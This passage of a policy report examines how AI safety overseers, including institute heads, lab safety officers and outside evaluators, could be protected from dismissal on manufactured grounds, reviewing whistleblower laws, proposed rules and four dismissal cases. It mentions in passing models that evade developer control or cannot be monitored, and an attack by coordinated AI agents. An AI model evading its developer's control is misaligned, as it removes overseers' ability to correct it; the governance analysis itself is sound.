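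The law covers employees who report that their company has broken SB 53 itself, for instance by making a false statement about catastrophic risk or ignoring its published safety framework. It also covers employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The harm must also result from certain causes, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model that evades its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack did far less damage than that, but an employee could argue that it revealed weaknesses that might allow something much worse.

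The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report, so an honest mistake is protected. As with federal whistleblowers, the burden of proof favours the employee, who has to show only that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

SB 53 also lets a court issue a temporary order before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. In deciding, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other staff. That requirement might have helped the inspectors general whom Donald Trump dismissed, because the judge in their case considered only their own loss. But the order cannot stop a company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct, and the company will say that a breach of confidentiality is unrelated.

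Other laws cover some of the people whom SB 53 misses.

| Law | Who is protected | Whom they may tell | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks at frontier developers | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence from the company |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee who reports a breach of the law | Government bodies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | The same |
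| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Supervisors and public bodies | Mainly on the employee |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work-related link | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases | The employer must justify its action once the worker shows a report and a detriment |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Federal authorities, Congress, managers | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence from the company |

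New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets safety duties for frontier developers but has no whistleblower section. Staff in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and breaches of the law.

The EU whistleblower directive's burden of proof favors employees the most, because a court must presume retaliation until the employer shows otherwise. The directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It will rarely help a researcher in San Francisco, though it might help a colleague in Paris or Dublin.

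Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would extend protection across the United States and cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. It would also bar employers from making staff waive these rights. Like the bills on CAISI, it will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

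### Staff who talk to a private evaluator

None of these laws lists a private evaluator among the people an employee may tell. METR is not a public authority and has no power over anyone at OpenAI. The EU's rule for public disclosures does not obviously apply either, because a private conversation with an evaluator does not put anything in the public domain.

Suppose that, in a case like Korbak's, a researcher warns a manager that nobody can monitor a new model, and then tells METR the same thing. SB 53 may protect the warning to the manager, but the company can openly give the conversation with METR as its reason for dismissal. The researcher can still sue over the internal warning, but has to show that it contributed to the decision, and the court may then accept the conversation with METR as the "legitimate, independent" reason that the statute requires.

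An employee is safer if the company has told them to work with an evaluator, because authorised disclosure is not a breach. But this protects them only while the employee and the company agree on what was authorised. If the investigation moved fast and people settled things in meetings and chats, the authorisation can be hard to prove afterwards.

AI company employees noticed the gap more than two years before the OpenAI dismissals. In June 2024 current and former staff published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whose text VentureBeat printed. They asked companies to commit voluntarily to providing an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise. Two months later Warren and Trahan, Democrats in Congress, asked OpenAI about its whistleblower protections to work out whether "federal intervention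 may be necessary".

Lawmakers had some reason to leave private evaluators out. An attorney general has legal duties and answers to voters, while anybody can set up an organisation and call it an evaluator. The field is also small, and people move between its organisations. Korbak came to OpenAI from Anthropic, Balesni co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the British government's institute. If employees could choose which outsiders see a secret model design, it might soon reach a competitor.

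That is a good argument against protecting every conversation with a safety group. It is weaker when the company has chosen the evaluator and signed a confidentiality agreement with it, because the information then stays within limits the company has accepted.

### Who can dismiss a safety lead

Employment in California is at will unless a contract says otherwise, so executives at OpenAI and Anthropic normally decide whether to dismiss safety staff. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

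Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee has been a committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can demand safety measures and halt the release of a model. But the terms do not require executives to ask the committee before they dismiss a safety researcher. A European bank, by contrast, must ask its board before it removes the head of risk. The committee relies on staff to tell it when something is wrong, so a dismissal that frightens them can weaken it even if its formal powers stay the same. Korbak and his colleagues wrote to the committee after they had lost their jobs.

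Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust offers less direct protection. Its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, and they elect a majority of the board, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. A company controlled by the founders holds a slim majority of the votes on almost everything else. The trust could replace directors who tolerated retaliation, and the new directors could replace the chief executive, but this would be a slow and drastic way to correct one unfair dismissal.

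In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic also promised to let staff report breaches anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. It said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These promises are useful, but the company can change them itself. The policy did not give the executive responsible for it a fixed term or protection from dismissal.

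In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, at the White House's request, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps implement a voluntary accord that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Companies can still replace the people on their safety teams, and each will hire its own auditor. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could still include rules on dismissal.

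### Outside evaluators

OpenAI cannot fire the staff of METR, an outside evaluator, but it can achieve a similar result by refusing them access to its next model. Evaluators need early access, often to versions of a model that the public never sees, and so far companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to grant it. They need not give a reason for refusing, or tell anyone that they have refused.

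METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much an evaluator depends on the developer. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. METR says that each company covered in its *Frontier Risk Report* (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) received a private report and had a say over which non-public evidence the published report included.

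Companies have honest reasons for reviewing these reports, which can contain trade secrets or show an attacker how to get past a safeguard. But a legal team can remove such details, and it is less clear why a communications team should have to approve the findings. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may also soften a report before the company sees it, which would leave no trace. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. That removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on the companies for access to their models.

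METR's main defence has been to disclose the conditions. Its post on GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a note about the agreement and OpenAI's power of approval. In its Hugging Face report, METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can therefore give the findings somewhat less weight, though they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

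Three people worked on that investigation at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. In a September letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the company whether it had restricted the information available to the investigators and accused it of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" (Blumenthal, 2026). Six days is not long to study an attack in which many AI agents coordinated, so such brief access would have limited the findings even if OpenAI withheld nothing.

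Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, which would let them see far more than a short test of a finished model does. But OpenAI can revoke an employee's access in an afternoon, and it could do the same to evaluators unless their contracts prevent it.

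## Which rules would make removal on manufactured grounds harder?

A good rule makes dismissal depend on whether the charge against the overseer is true and serious. Judges can check that without knowing what the decision-maker was thinking. The check has to come before the overseer leaves, because few overseers who lost their posts returned to them.

Recent proposals for auditing AI companies cover who auditors report to, who pays them and what they can see. Most of the dismissal rules suggested here are inferences from older fields such as banking and nuclear power.

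### Rules for the head of an institute

Six rules would address most of the tactics governments have used against technical overseers. The table's last column assumes the institute is a unit of the US Commerce Department, as CAISI is.

| Rule | Tactic it blocks | How a government could evade it | Prospects in the US after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-year term, with no renewal | Holding back reappointment to punish a critic | Ending the term early or abolishing the office | The term could stand, but the president could cut it short |
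| A closed list of grounds | "Lost confidence", disagreement with findings | Calling a disagreement a failure to do the job | Poor |
| Written charges with evidence | Changing the reason later | Listing every charge imaginable | Good for a duty to give reasons, doubtful if removal must wait |
| Fact-finding by an outside panel | A hearing before the leader's allies | Cutting the panel's money or ignoring its report | Poor if binding, better if advisory |
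| A named deputy takes over | Installing an ally or leaving the post empty | Dismissing the deputy too | Fairly good |
| Duties to publish that bind any successor | Removing the head to bury a finding | Classifying results or testing less | Good |

The closed list could have five entries: incapacity, persistent failure to do the job, serious misconduct that bears on the job, a conflict of interest that the head refuses to resolve, and a serious breach of security. It would expressly exclude disagreement with the institute's findings. The word "cause" alone is too loose. In Lisa Cook's case, the government read it so broadly that the Federal Reserve's protection would have turned into "at-will employment", in the words of Chief Justice John Roberts, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026).

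A closed list also protects against accusations that are baseless but sincere. Under one, Donald Trump could have dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the labour statistics commissioner, only if she had actually rigged the job figures. It would not have mattered whether he believed she had.

A government could evade the list by describing a disagreement as incompetence. A commerce secretary who dislikes a finding can always say the tests were slow or sloppy, and sometimes that will be true. If the institute publishes its methods before it runs a test, outside scientists can say whether the head followed them.

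Critics of tenure worry that a closed list of grounds for removal will keep incompetent people in office, but bad overseers can stay even when removal requires no cause. Joseph Cuffari, the homeland security inspector general, stayed in office although his peers found that he had abused his authority and no president needed cause to remove him. A leader who can dismiss an overseer at will may be happy to keep a weak one. Letting someone else start the process would help, much as shareholders in the EU can ask a court to dismiss a lenient auditor. For instance, a majority of the institute's scientific advisers could demand an inquiry into its head.

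The inquiry should be run by people the remover did not choose. Congress's audit office could keep a list of retired judges and experienced testers, and draw three of them by lot to form a panel. The panel would need its own budget and a deadline of perhaps 45 days, since the disciplinary committee for inspectors general has often taken more than a year. It would only find facts, and the secretary would still decide whether the proven facts justified dismissal.

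Written charges would limit the panel to what the secretary had alleged. If the secretary learned of new misconduct, he or she could add it to the charges, and the head would get time to answer. The State Department made new accusations against its inspector general, Steve Linick, weeks after his removal, and under this rule it could not have used them to justify removing him.

A binding panel would probably be unconstitutional for a unit of the Commerce Department. A weaker version might be constitutional if the president could dismiss the head immediately and the panel then reported publicly on whether the stated reason was true. The House of Representatives considered something similar in 1978, when it proposed that Congress's audit office investigate each removal of an inspector general. The report would not restore anyone's job, but a leader would know in advance that a false charge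 would probably be exposed.

### Keeping the findings public

Of the six rules, publication duties are the most promising for the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. A duty that applied to a single institute would probably survive a court challenge, but this is not certain because it would be less general than those rules.

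The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would establish CAISI in law, leaves publication to the director's discretion. It would also send the centre's publications through NIST's internal review process without setting a deadline, so an official who wanted to suppress a report could leave it in review.

A stronger clause would require a public summary within 60 days after each test ends, with any dangerous details in a classified annex for the relevant congressional committees. The centre would also list every test in a public register on the day it began, so that people could see if one was abandoned or never published. The bill's confidentiality clause should also exclude the centre's own test results from its definition of company information.

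An administration could still classify everything or stop testing, but a register would at least make a sudden drop in testing obvious. The named deputy would also help, because a career scientist who already knew the unfinished work would take over the same day. Congress adopted a similar rule for acting inspectors general in 2022. However, the president could dismiss the deputy too, or nominate an ally to the permanent post.

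The objection about democratic control has some force even against a body that only runs tests. The U.S. Supreme Court's summary of *Slaughter* warns against forcing a president to keep subordinates "with whom he cannot work". That concern is reasonable for advisers. The House committee's bill would give CAISI's director a seat in White House discussions of AI policy, and a president should be free to choose who attends them. It would be better to give that seat to a political appointee and let the protected head run the tests. Elected leaders would still appoint the head, set the budget, choose broad priorities and decide how to respond to the results.

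### Should the institute leave the executive branch?

An office that worked for Congress could probably keep all six rules. The Court says its 1935 ruling now establishes only that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" need not be subject to presidential removal. The obvious model is Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, whose head Congress can remove only by impeachment or for listed causes such as neglect of duty.

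An oversight office whose head Congress can remove could not enforce anything, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. The office could not license auditors or order a company to delay a release. It might also find it harder to work with the intelligence agencies on classified tests, and developers might not volunteer their models to it. It would also depend on the goodwill of Congress, which AI companies also lobby.

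H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary study turning the centre into an agency in its own right. But the agency would still belong to the Commerce Department, so the change would raise its status without making its head harder to dismiss.

A non-profit institute would be out of reach of both the president and Congress. But its donors could still stop funding it, and AI companies could refuse it access to their models, which is roughly METR's position now.

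Dividing the work looks like the best option. The Commerce Department would keep the classified tests, the standards and any licensing, under a head whom the president could dismiss. A small office under Congress, with a head protected from dismissal, would repeat a sample of the unclassified tests and publish the results. Dismissing the Commerce official would then do much less to hide test results. Taxpayers would pay for some tests twice, and developers would deal with two offices. Congress would also have to pass a law, which the president might veto.

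None of this constrains other countries. Britain's Parliament could give the head of its AI Security Institute the whole package in an ordinary statute.

### Rules for a lab safety officer

*Slaughter* concerns federal officials, so companies could adopt most of the following rules by contract, and lawmakers could require them.

The head of safety should report to independent directors, who are not executives and have no other significant tie to the company. Published proposals recommend a similar arrangement for internal audit, the department that checks whether a company's controls work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) explains that internal auditors report to the board's audit committee to avoid conflicts of interest with the business. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a chief audit executive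 who proposes a plan of work for the board to approve.

These proposals concern reporting lines. A further rule, borrowed from European banks, would require the same directors to approve the safety head's dismissal. This would stop a chief executive from removing a safety head who was about to give the board bad news. A company could evade the rule by keeping the safety head in post but taking away their staff, computing budget or access to models, so the rule should treat those changes as removal too.

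The directors may also side with the chief executive, as HBOS's board might have done in Paul Moore's case. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning that internal audit would struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. The directors should therefore have to record their reasons, which a court or regulator could read later.

A board cannot hear every case, so more junior safety staff need a review before dismissal, like the one at the Millstone nuclear plant. The review panel should include someone from outside the company and see how managers treated everyone else who broke the same rule in the past two years. That would expose a manager who enforced a widely ignored rule against one critic. Managers might press the person to resign to avoid the review, so anyone who resigns under threat of dismissal should also be able to request one.

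When OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers in October, it said it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust", ABC News reported. That is a fair requirement for people who handle unreleased models. But nobody else can verify that a manager has lost trust in an employee, so the panel should ask what the employee did to cause the loss and judge that conduct.

### Talking to outsiders without leaking

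Written approval of contacts with outside evaluators would prevent disputes like the one Tomek Korbak, one of the three, had with OpenAI over METR. The approval would name the evaluator, the subjects staff could discuss and the messaging system to use, and would require staff to keep the messages. An employee who followed its terms could not lose their job over the conversation. A company could undermine this protection by approving so little that normal work became a breach. To guard against that, the evaluator should also sign the document, and the review panel should read any ambiguity in the employee's favour.

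AI companies have good reason to worry about leaks. According to ArcaMax, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the Obernolte–Trahan draft bill because it could put trade secrets at risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on leading AI companies, suggests giving auditors monitored devices or having them work on company premises. Written channels with saved messages fit well with those precautions. They also protect the company by allowing it to prove a leak, which is much harder when messages disappear.

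The whistleblower section of the House of Representatives draft covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers, but does not mention outside evaluators. The same draft would create licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, and an amendment could add them to the list. That would protect conversations with a small group of firms that already have duties of confidentiality, but companies could still punish other disclosures.

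The company's auditor should also learn why a safety lead has left. The draft already gives auditors a basis for asking, because they must assess whether the company has empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance. A clearer rule would require the company to send its reasons to the auditor, the regulator and the person dismissed within four business days. This would stop a company from passing off a dismissal as a routine departure. Companies would probably respond with vague reasons, so the auditor should be free to interview the person who left.

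### The burden of proof, money and the right to reply

The company should have to prove its case, because it has the documents. The draft bill would largely achieve this by borrowing the contributing-factor test from an existing whistleblower law for airline workers. If the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide, the employee could go to court and ask for a jury, and the company could not force the employee into private arbitration first. Employees who won would get their jobs back and double back pay.

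The draft covers reports of what an employee reasonably believes is a breach of federal AI law. It also covers disclosures protected by the federal whistleblower statute, including reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But Congress wrote that statute for government employees, so a company might dispute how far it protects a researcher who reported a dangerous model that broke no federal rule. The draft would override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call. If those included the whistleblower section of California's SB 53, some safety staff could lose its clearer protection for reports of catastrophic risk.

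Safety researchers may receive much of their pay in shares that they get only if they stay, so the threat of dismissal is powerful. They should keep earning those shares during a review, and a neutral party should hold the shares during any lawsuit. The company could take them back if it proved a serious breach. A company could get round this protection by awarding smaller grants to staff it considers troublesome, which the review panel could detect only by comparing pay. The company should also cover reasonable legal costs up to a limit, since even a well-protected official can face high legal bills, as Cook did.

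A rule could give departing overseers the right to publish a statement, similar to the letter that a dismissed auditor files with the US securities regulator. The company would have five days to ask a neutral reviewer to remove specific secrets, but it could not block criticism. The right would matter most for people who sign settlements, because the statement would come out before negotiations began. Companies might still threaten to sue for defamation, and some people will stay silent because they want another job in the industry.

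### Notice and completion rights for evaluators

A company should not be able to drop an outside evaluator in the middle of an unwelcome test. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would help by requiring large developers to hire a licensed auditor and answer its reasonable requests for information, with penalties of up to $1 million a day if they refused. The auditor would have to describe any serious limits on its access in its report. But the draft has no rule on replacing one auditor with another, so a developer could look for a more lenient firm.

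*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, with stricter independence rules at higher levels. At the first level, auditors mainly disclose conflicts of interest. The second adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and bars auditors from relying too heavily on one client. At the third, the lead auditor stays for several years, someone other than the audited company pays for the audit, and an oversight body reads the full reports. The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

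Longer contracts and outside funding would remove much of the pressure to please a client, but they would also cost more. The proposal roughly estimates that a second-level audit would cost $1 million or more. Under the House draft, the audits would take place twice a year at companies with revenues above $500 million. Two audits at $1 million each would cost the smallest of those companies about 0.4 percent of its revenue, which seems affordable.

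Notice and completion rights would also make removal on manufactured grounds harder. The company would have to tell the evaluator and the regulator why it was ending the relationship. The evaluator could finish any test under way, publish the fact that it had lost access, and explain its side to its successor. How much notice it needs depends on how often models come out. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases occur about every 110 days. If only 30 days' notice were required, a company could give it just after one release and be rid of the evaluator well before the next. It would be safer to let the evaluator stay until it has tested the next major model, or for a year at most.

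A company could still keep a disliked evaluator but give it slow servers or an outdated version of the model. The duty to report limits on access would deter some of that. Twenty House Democrats wanted a stronger incentive. Constantin reported that they asked OpenAI to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight exists. A permanent rule might bar a company without a working evaluator from releasing its next major model.

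Companies also need to be able to replace careless or incompetent evaluators, and completion rights let them do so once the current work is finished. If an evaluator leaks secrets, the company should be able to cut off the evaluator's access at once and hand the unfinished tests to another licensed firm that the regulator chooses.

Another weakness of the draft is that CAISI's director would grant and revoke the auditors' licences. The president could therefore pressure every auditor by replacing one official. Some grounds for revocation are broad, such as a finding that new technology has made an auditor's methods obsolete. *Slaughter* makes it very hard to protect the director, but Congress could protect the auditors. It could require written findings and an expert panel's advice before a revocation. It could also let auditors appeal to a court and finish their current work unless they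 had committed fraud. The draft already provides for expert panels to advise on licences.

### Can paid suspension deal with a real emergency?

All these procedures take time, and some dangers require immediate action. If a company learns that its head of safety may be selling model weights (the files that contain a trained model) to a foreign government, it should cut off that person's access within minutes. The same applies to an institute head with security clearance who comes under similar suspicion.

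Paid suspension deals with most of this problem. The danger comes from the suspect's access to the models and authority to make decisions, and the employer can withdraw both immediately. Paying a salary for another six weeks adds little to the risk. The suspect would still know the secrets they had learned, but dismissal would not change that.

Suspension can also become a way to remove someone without admitting it. Gerald Walpin, the inspector general, never returned from his paid leave, Robert Whitmore's lasted two years, and Latvia's ban on its central bank governor could have lasted for the rest of his term. A suspension therefore needs limits:

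- The employer gives written reasons within two days.
- A neutral person decides within a week whether there are "sufficient indications" of a serious threat, the test that the EU's top court used in the Latvian case. That person can see secret evidence in private.
- It ends after 45 days unless the panel extends it because of continuing danger.
- The named deputy takes over all the officer's powers, including any power to object to a release.
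- The suspended officer gets supervised access to the records needed to answer the charges.

Even 45 days could do damage, since that is about 40 percent of the average gap between major releases. A chief executive could suspend a safety lead just before a decision and launch the model before the review ended. If the safety lead had already objected to the release, the independent directors should have to approve the launch.

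With those limits, suspension answers the objection about emergencies fairly well, but it protects the officer's reputation less well. News that a company suspects its safety lead of spying could ruin that person's career even if the panel cleared them, so employers should keep suspensions confidential unless the officer wants to speak. In the United States, the limits could apply to companies and to an office under Congress, but they would probably not bind a president who can dismiss the official anyway.

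### How the rules would have worked in four cases

The table is based on a hypothetical in which both sets of rules covered each person. It also assumes that the courts would have enforced them, except where the last column mentions a legal obstacle.

| Case | What the institute head's rules would have changed | What the lab officer's rules would have changed | What neither would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
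| Lisa Cook, Federal Reserve | A neutral panel could have established within weeks what she signed and why | The president would have had to prove the charge, and she would have had help with legal costs | The public accusation, or her removal if the panel found deliberate fraud |
| The 17 inspectors general dismissed in January 2025 | "Changing priorities" would not have been a valid ground, and a register would have shown their unfinished work | A review would have come first, and their pay would have continued | A president's willingness to ignore the law, or the constitutional case against a closed list |
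| Collin Burns, CAISI | The Commerce Department would have had to name a ground, and could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic | He could have published his own account | The president's probable power to remove him anyway under *Slaughter* |
| The three OpenAI researchers | They would have had written charges, and outsiders would have established the facts | Written channels would have shown which contacts OpenAI allowed, and a panel would have compared their treatment with other people's | Dismissal for a proven leak, or the loss of messages that had already disappeared |

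A neutral panel would have helped Cook the most. She already has notice, a fixed term and a court order that keeps her in office, but the White House has chosen the people who will hear her answer. Congress could change that and still leave the decision to the president. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could specify how hearings for Federal Reserve governors must work.

The inspectors general already had a right to notice and reasons, but the White House ignored it, so better rules would have needed a better remedy. Congress could say that a dismissal without the required steps has no effect. It could also tell judges to count the loss of oversight as a harm when they decide whether to reinstate someone, much as SB 53 makes California's courts consider the effect on other staff. The Supreme Court might still refuse to let inspectors stay in office against a president's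 wishes, so the register and the duty to publish would be safer measures.

The Commerce Department says Burns was still completing his paperwork when it changed its mind. Protection should start when the government announces an appointment, because officials could otherwise avoid it by acting in the first week. A duty to publish, unlike tenure, might also have kept some of CAISI's reports, such as the comparisons with Chinese models, coming during the later pause.

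A review might not have saved the three OpenAI researchers' jobs. If preserved messages had shown that one of them gave an outsider details of an unreleased model without permission, a fair panel could have approved that person's dismissal. The panel might have decided each case differently because, by their own accounts, OpenAI accused the researchers of quite different things.
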